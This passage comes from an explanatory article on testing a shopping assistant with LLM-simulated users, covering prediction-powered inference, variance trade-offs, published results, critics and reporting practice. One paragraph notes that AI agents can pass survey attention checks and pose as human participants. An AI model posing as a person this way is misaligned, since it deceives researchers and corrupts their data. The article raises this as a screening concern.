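Finally, the team divides its 50 participants. It uses data from ten to choose the models and improve the prompts, and doesn't look at data from the other 40 until the simulation is finished. If it instead tried 20 prompts and kept the one that produced an average satisfaction closest to that of the 40, the prompt would match those people partly by luck. Their average could easily be 0.3 points away from that of customers in general, and the close match would hide this. Wang and colleagues add that the people used for tuning count toward the total data used, so this is a study of 50 people even though the final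 results come from 40.

### What the people are for

The team uses the 40 participants to study choices, giving up and trust, which simulated users handle worst. To study choices, it makes buying optional. To study giving up, it promises full payment to anyone who stops early and records when they stop. To study trust, it asks participants for a rating and includes a few wrong recommendations to see who follows them.

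Suppose each participant does two tasks, for a total of 80 sessions. If people abandon 12 of those sessions, the abandonment rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 23%, even if every session is treated as independent. That's enough to notice a serious problem but not to tell 15% from 10%.

The team also has to make sure that its human participants are not AI agents, which Wang and colleagues warn can pass the attention checks commonly used in online surveys. A short video call would make it harder for an agent to pose as a participant, although it adds to the cost.

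### Combining many simulated sessions with a few human ones

The 40 people give an unbiased but imprecise average, while simulated sessions are plentiful but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The team calculates the average simulated rating and adds the average difference between people and their own digital twins:

estimate = average of all simulated ratings + average of (human rating − twin's rating)

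Suppose 1,000 simulated customers give an average satisfaction rating of 3.97. The 40 human participants average 4.50 and their simulated twins average 3.95, a difference of 0.55. Adding that difference to 3.97 gives a corrected estimate of 4.52.

The simulated users and the human participants must represent the same customers. For example, a team could survey 1,000 customers about their backgrounds, build a persona from each response, and invite 40 of those customers at random to take part in the test. If a persona generator had invented the 1,000 personas instead, a correction learned from the 40 customers might not apply to them. Skipping the correction is worse, because replacing missing human answers with simulated ones biases the result unless the model is right on average (*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, 2026).

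The correction removes the average error but adds noise of its own. If ρ is the correlation between people's ratings and their twins' ratings, the variance of the estimate is

variance = s²(twin)/N + [s²(human) + s²(twin) − 2ρ × s(human) × s(twin)]/n

Here s is the standard deviation, N is the number of simulated customers and n is the number of people. With N at 1,000, the first term is almost zero. The Rufus study supplies realistic values for satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 0.91 for people and 0.59 for twins. If the twins' ratings are unrelated to those of their own people, ρ is 0:

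standard error with simulation = √((0.91² + 0.59²)/40) ≈ 0.17

standard error with people alone = 0.91/√40 ≈ 0.14

Adding 1,000 simulated customers has made the estimate less precise. It is now about as precise as an average from 28 people, even though the team had 40 participants.

The simulation starts to help when the last term in the brackets outweighs the twins' own variance:

break-even ρ = s(twin) / (2 × s(human)) = 0.59 / 1.82 ≈ 0.32

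The average correlation of about 0.2 in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* would fall short of that.

A weighted version avoids the loss by multiplying every simulated rating by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × average of all simulated ratings + average of (human rating − λ × twin's rating)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human average. For a very large N, the best value is λ = ρ × s(human)/s(twin). If that value is within the allowed range, it reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². Otherwise, the best λ is the nearest limit, and the reduction no longer equals ρ².

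| Correlation ρ | Standard error at full weight | Best λ | Standard error at best λ | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 0 | 0.144 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.155 | 0.31 | 0.141 | 42 |
| 0.32 | 0.144 | 0.49 | 0.136 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.77 | 0.125 | 53 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the simulation is worth fewer than two extra participants. Those participants would cost under $20 at the Rufus study's rate of pay, while 1,000 simulated conversations would cost $230 at the price Yao and colleagues paid for GPT-4. Newer models may be cheaper, and recruiting has costs beyond participants' pay, but the simulation still saves little.

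The table also assumes that the team knows ρ. With only 40 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the team could easily choose a poor λ.

### How much the correction has saved in practice

Wang and colleagues tested the method on digital twins of 2,058 Americans, each built from the person's answers to hundreds of questions. For 12 classic behavioral experiments, they calculated the correlation between people and their twins within each condition. The median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26.

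They then tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. This requires ρ² to exceed the missing share, so ρ must be above √0.1, or about 0.32. The twins never met this requirement in studies of the original size. In an experiment on framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 in people). But the correlation between the twins' responses and people's was only 0.003, so the twins didn't help predict which people would respond unusually.

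A second test used newer models and questions about political parties, where knowing someone's party should help. Variance fell by at most 6.9%, and only with a weight estimated from the full human sample. With weights estimated from small samples, the result was often less precise than the human data alone. This was a demanding test because it also applied a correction from one group of people to another.

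Two other papers report better results. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), correcting simulated survey answers helped as much as adding about 7% more human participants on average, and 14% at best. In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025), GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions of review ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.86. The correction cut the variance by 37% to 62%, with the largest reduction when human ratings were scarce. Reviews are presumably an easy case, since a written review reveals much of what its author thought.

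People's earlier answers can also serve as the predictor, in place of a simulated user. In another application in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, answers from an earlier survey correlated at 0.816 with the same people's later answers. A team with old ratings from the same customers may find those ratings more useful than digital twins.

Researchers have also adapted the approach to other situations. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) includes a test for cases where the simulation predicts only which version is better. The test favors the predicted direction, so it needs fewer participants if the prediction is right and more if it is wrong. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) addresses questions that no person has answered yet by applying the relationship between simulated and human answers found on other questions. This would suit a new assistant only if the relationship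 stays the same.

For its first study, the team should report the human average as its main result. The team can use the 40 pairs to check whether its twins predict individual ratings well enough to be worth including in the next study.

### Researchers, vendors and critics

Many practitioners and researchers would accept the pilot described above. In *Real Users vs. Synthetic* (2026), the design consultancy Blink UX recommends using simulated users to try out interview guides and early concepts, but not to replace people. Zhu and colleagues are more ambitious about whom simulation can reach, and include a study of healthcare access with 900 personas from India. They still describe their results as hypotheses to test with people.

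Vendors emphasize savings. According to Prototypr's *We tested our product with 40 synthetic users*, recruiting takes two to six weeks and an agency charges $5,000 to $15,000 per study, so many teams skip research and rely on intuition. This is a fair point, since such a team would otherwise run no test. But the savings are easy to overstate. Paying 40 people at the Rufus study's rate costs about $390, so most of an agency's fee must be for other work, some of which a careful simulated study also needs. Lewis and Sauro add that simulated users can't leak an unreleased product, so nobody has to sign a confidentiality agreement.

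Some vendors set stricter limits on the use of simulated users than their marketing suggests. *Synthetic User Testing*, a guide from the vendor TheySaid, calls the output of such tests a "directional signal" and says checking it with people is mandatory.

In May 2025, Jakob Nielsen suggested that AI trained on large amounts of user research might get better at predicting usability problems, which could reduce the need to observe users. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) writes that simulated users can broaden the range of ideas early in a design, but that their feedback is too nice. Later in October, he added that real users reveal what simulated ones miss. These positions are compatible, because a team that uses simulated users to generate ideas can discard the bad ones, but a team that relies on them to judge a design may believe misleading feedback.

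Nielsen Norman Group, the consultancy he co-founded, takes a firmer line. Its simulated survey led to the same conclusion as its human one, but its article includes a section headed "Synthetic-User Research Is Still Not User Research". One of its objections is that such platforms give researchers little control over how they present a question.

Smashing Magazine's *How To Argue Against AI-First Research* (2025) calls simulated user testing dangerous and expensive. In *Deus ex Machina* (2026), Pinsky is most concerned about the people it leaves out. Every later step of a design depends on the personas chosen at the start, and Pinsky argues that personas already exclude some groups, give others only token representation or lose them in averages. The method suits public services particularly badly because they have to work for everyone and have no ideal user. Pinsky, who works in that field,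 has never had an AI write in to report that it couldn't get two-factor authentication to work.

Another critic, cited in the essay, argues that simulated users lack the friction of real ones and so make a team more confident in decisions it already favored. This is a good reply to the vendors' comparison with gut feeling, because a team with 40 satisfied simulated users may be less alert to signs of trouble after launch than a team that knows it is guessing.

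The evidence on dialect from customer-service tests supports Pinsky's worry that some groups would lose out. Simulation is also attractive when a group is hard to recruit, but the same shortage of participants leaves few people to check the simulation against, so errors about that group are likely to go unnoticed.

Simulation could still give these groups limited help. One of Touir and colleagues' personas was color-blind and had to filter products by color, a task that quickly tests whether a control depends on color alone. Simulations like this can catch a known kind of barrier before a color-blind participant has to struggle with it, but they miss barriers that nobody thought to describe in a persona.

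The store's team can act on both points by using the money it saves on the pilot to recruit people whom ordinary panels often miss. It might reserve 12 of its 40 places for customers over 60, people who use screen readers and people shopping in a second language. It then has to weight the answers in any overall average so that these groups don't count for more than their share of customers.

### Reporting simulated data

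The team should give separate numbers for people and simulated users, and label every chart to show which it covers. "We tested the assistant with 1,040 users" would be misleading if 1,000 of them were simulated. Wang and colleagues also want researchers to report how many people they used to choose the simulation, to correct it and to confirm the result. If the team combines the two kinds of data, it should state how much precision the simulated data added, even if it added none.

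Readers also need to know which models ran, when, and with what personas and instructions. In a study of a revised client contract by Zhu and colleagues, simulated clients with personas preferred one revision by 17 percentage points, but in a run without personas they preferred the other by about 16. Other parts of the prompt also differed, so the personas may not be the only cause, but readers couldn't judge either figure without knowing the setup.

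Nielsen Norman Group's article is a good example of such disclosure. It names the platform, mentions the reworded questions and dates the simulated answers to February 2026. The date is useful because the article appeared eight months later, when newer models might have answered differently.

The team should also report failed sessions. If the sessions of 60 of the 1,000 simulated customers crashed on the hardest task and the team left them out, the assistant would look better than it was. Touir and colleagues' system keeps the persona's prompt and steps, along with the evidence for each reported problem, so that others can check them. The team should keep similar records and pass doubtful cases to a person instead of counting them as findings.

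Quotations from simulated users need the most careful labeling. A remark such as "I felt rushed when it asked for my budget" sounds like a customer's experience, and once someone copies it into a presentation, readers can't tell from the words that a model wrote it. The label has to be part of the quotation, because a note on the methods page won't be copied with it.
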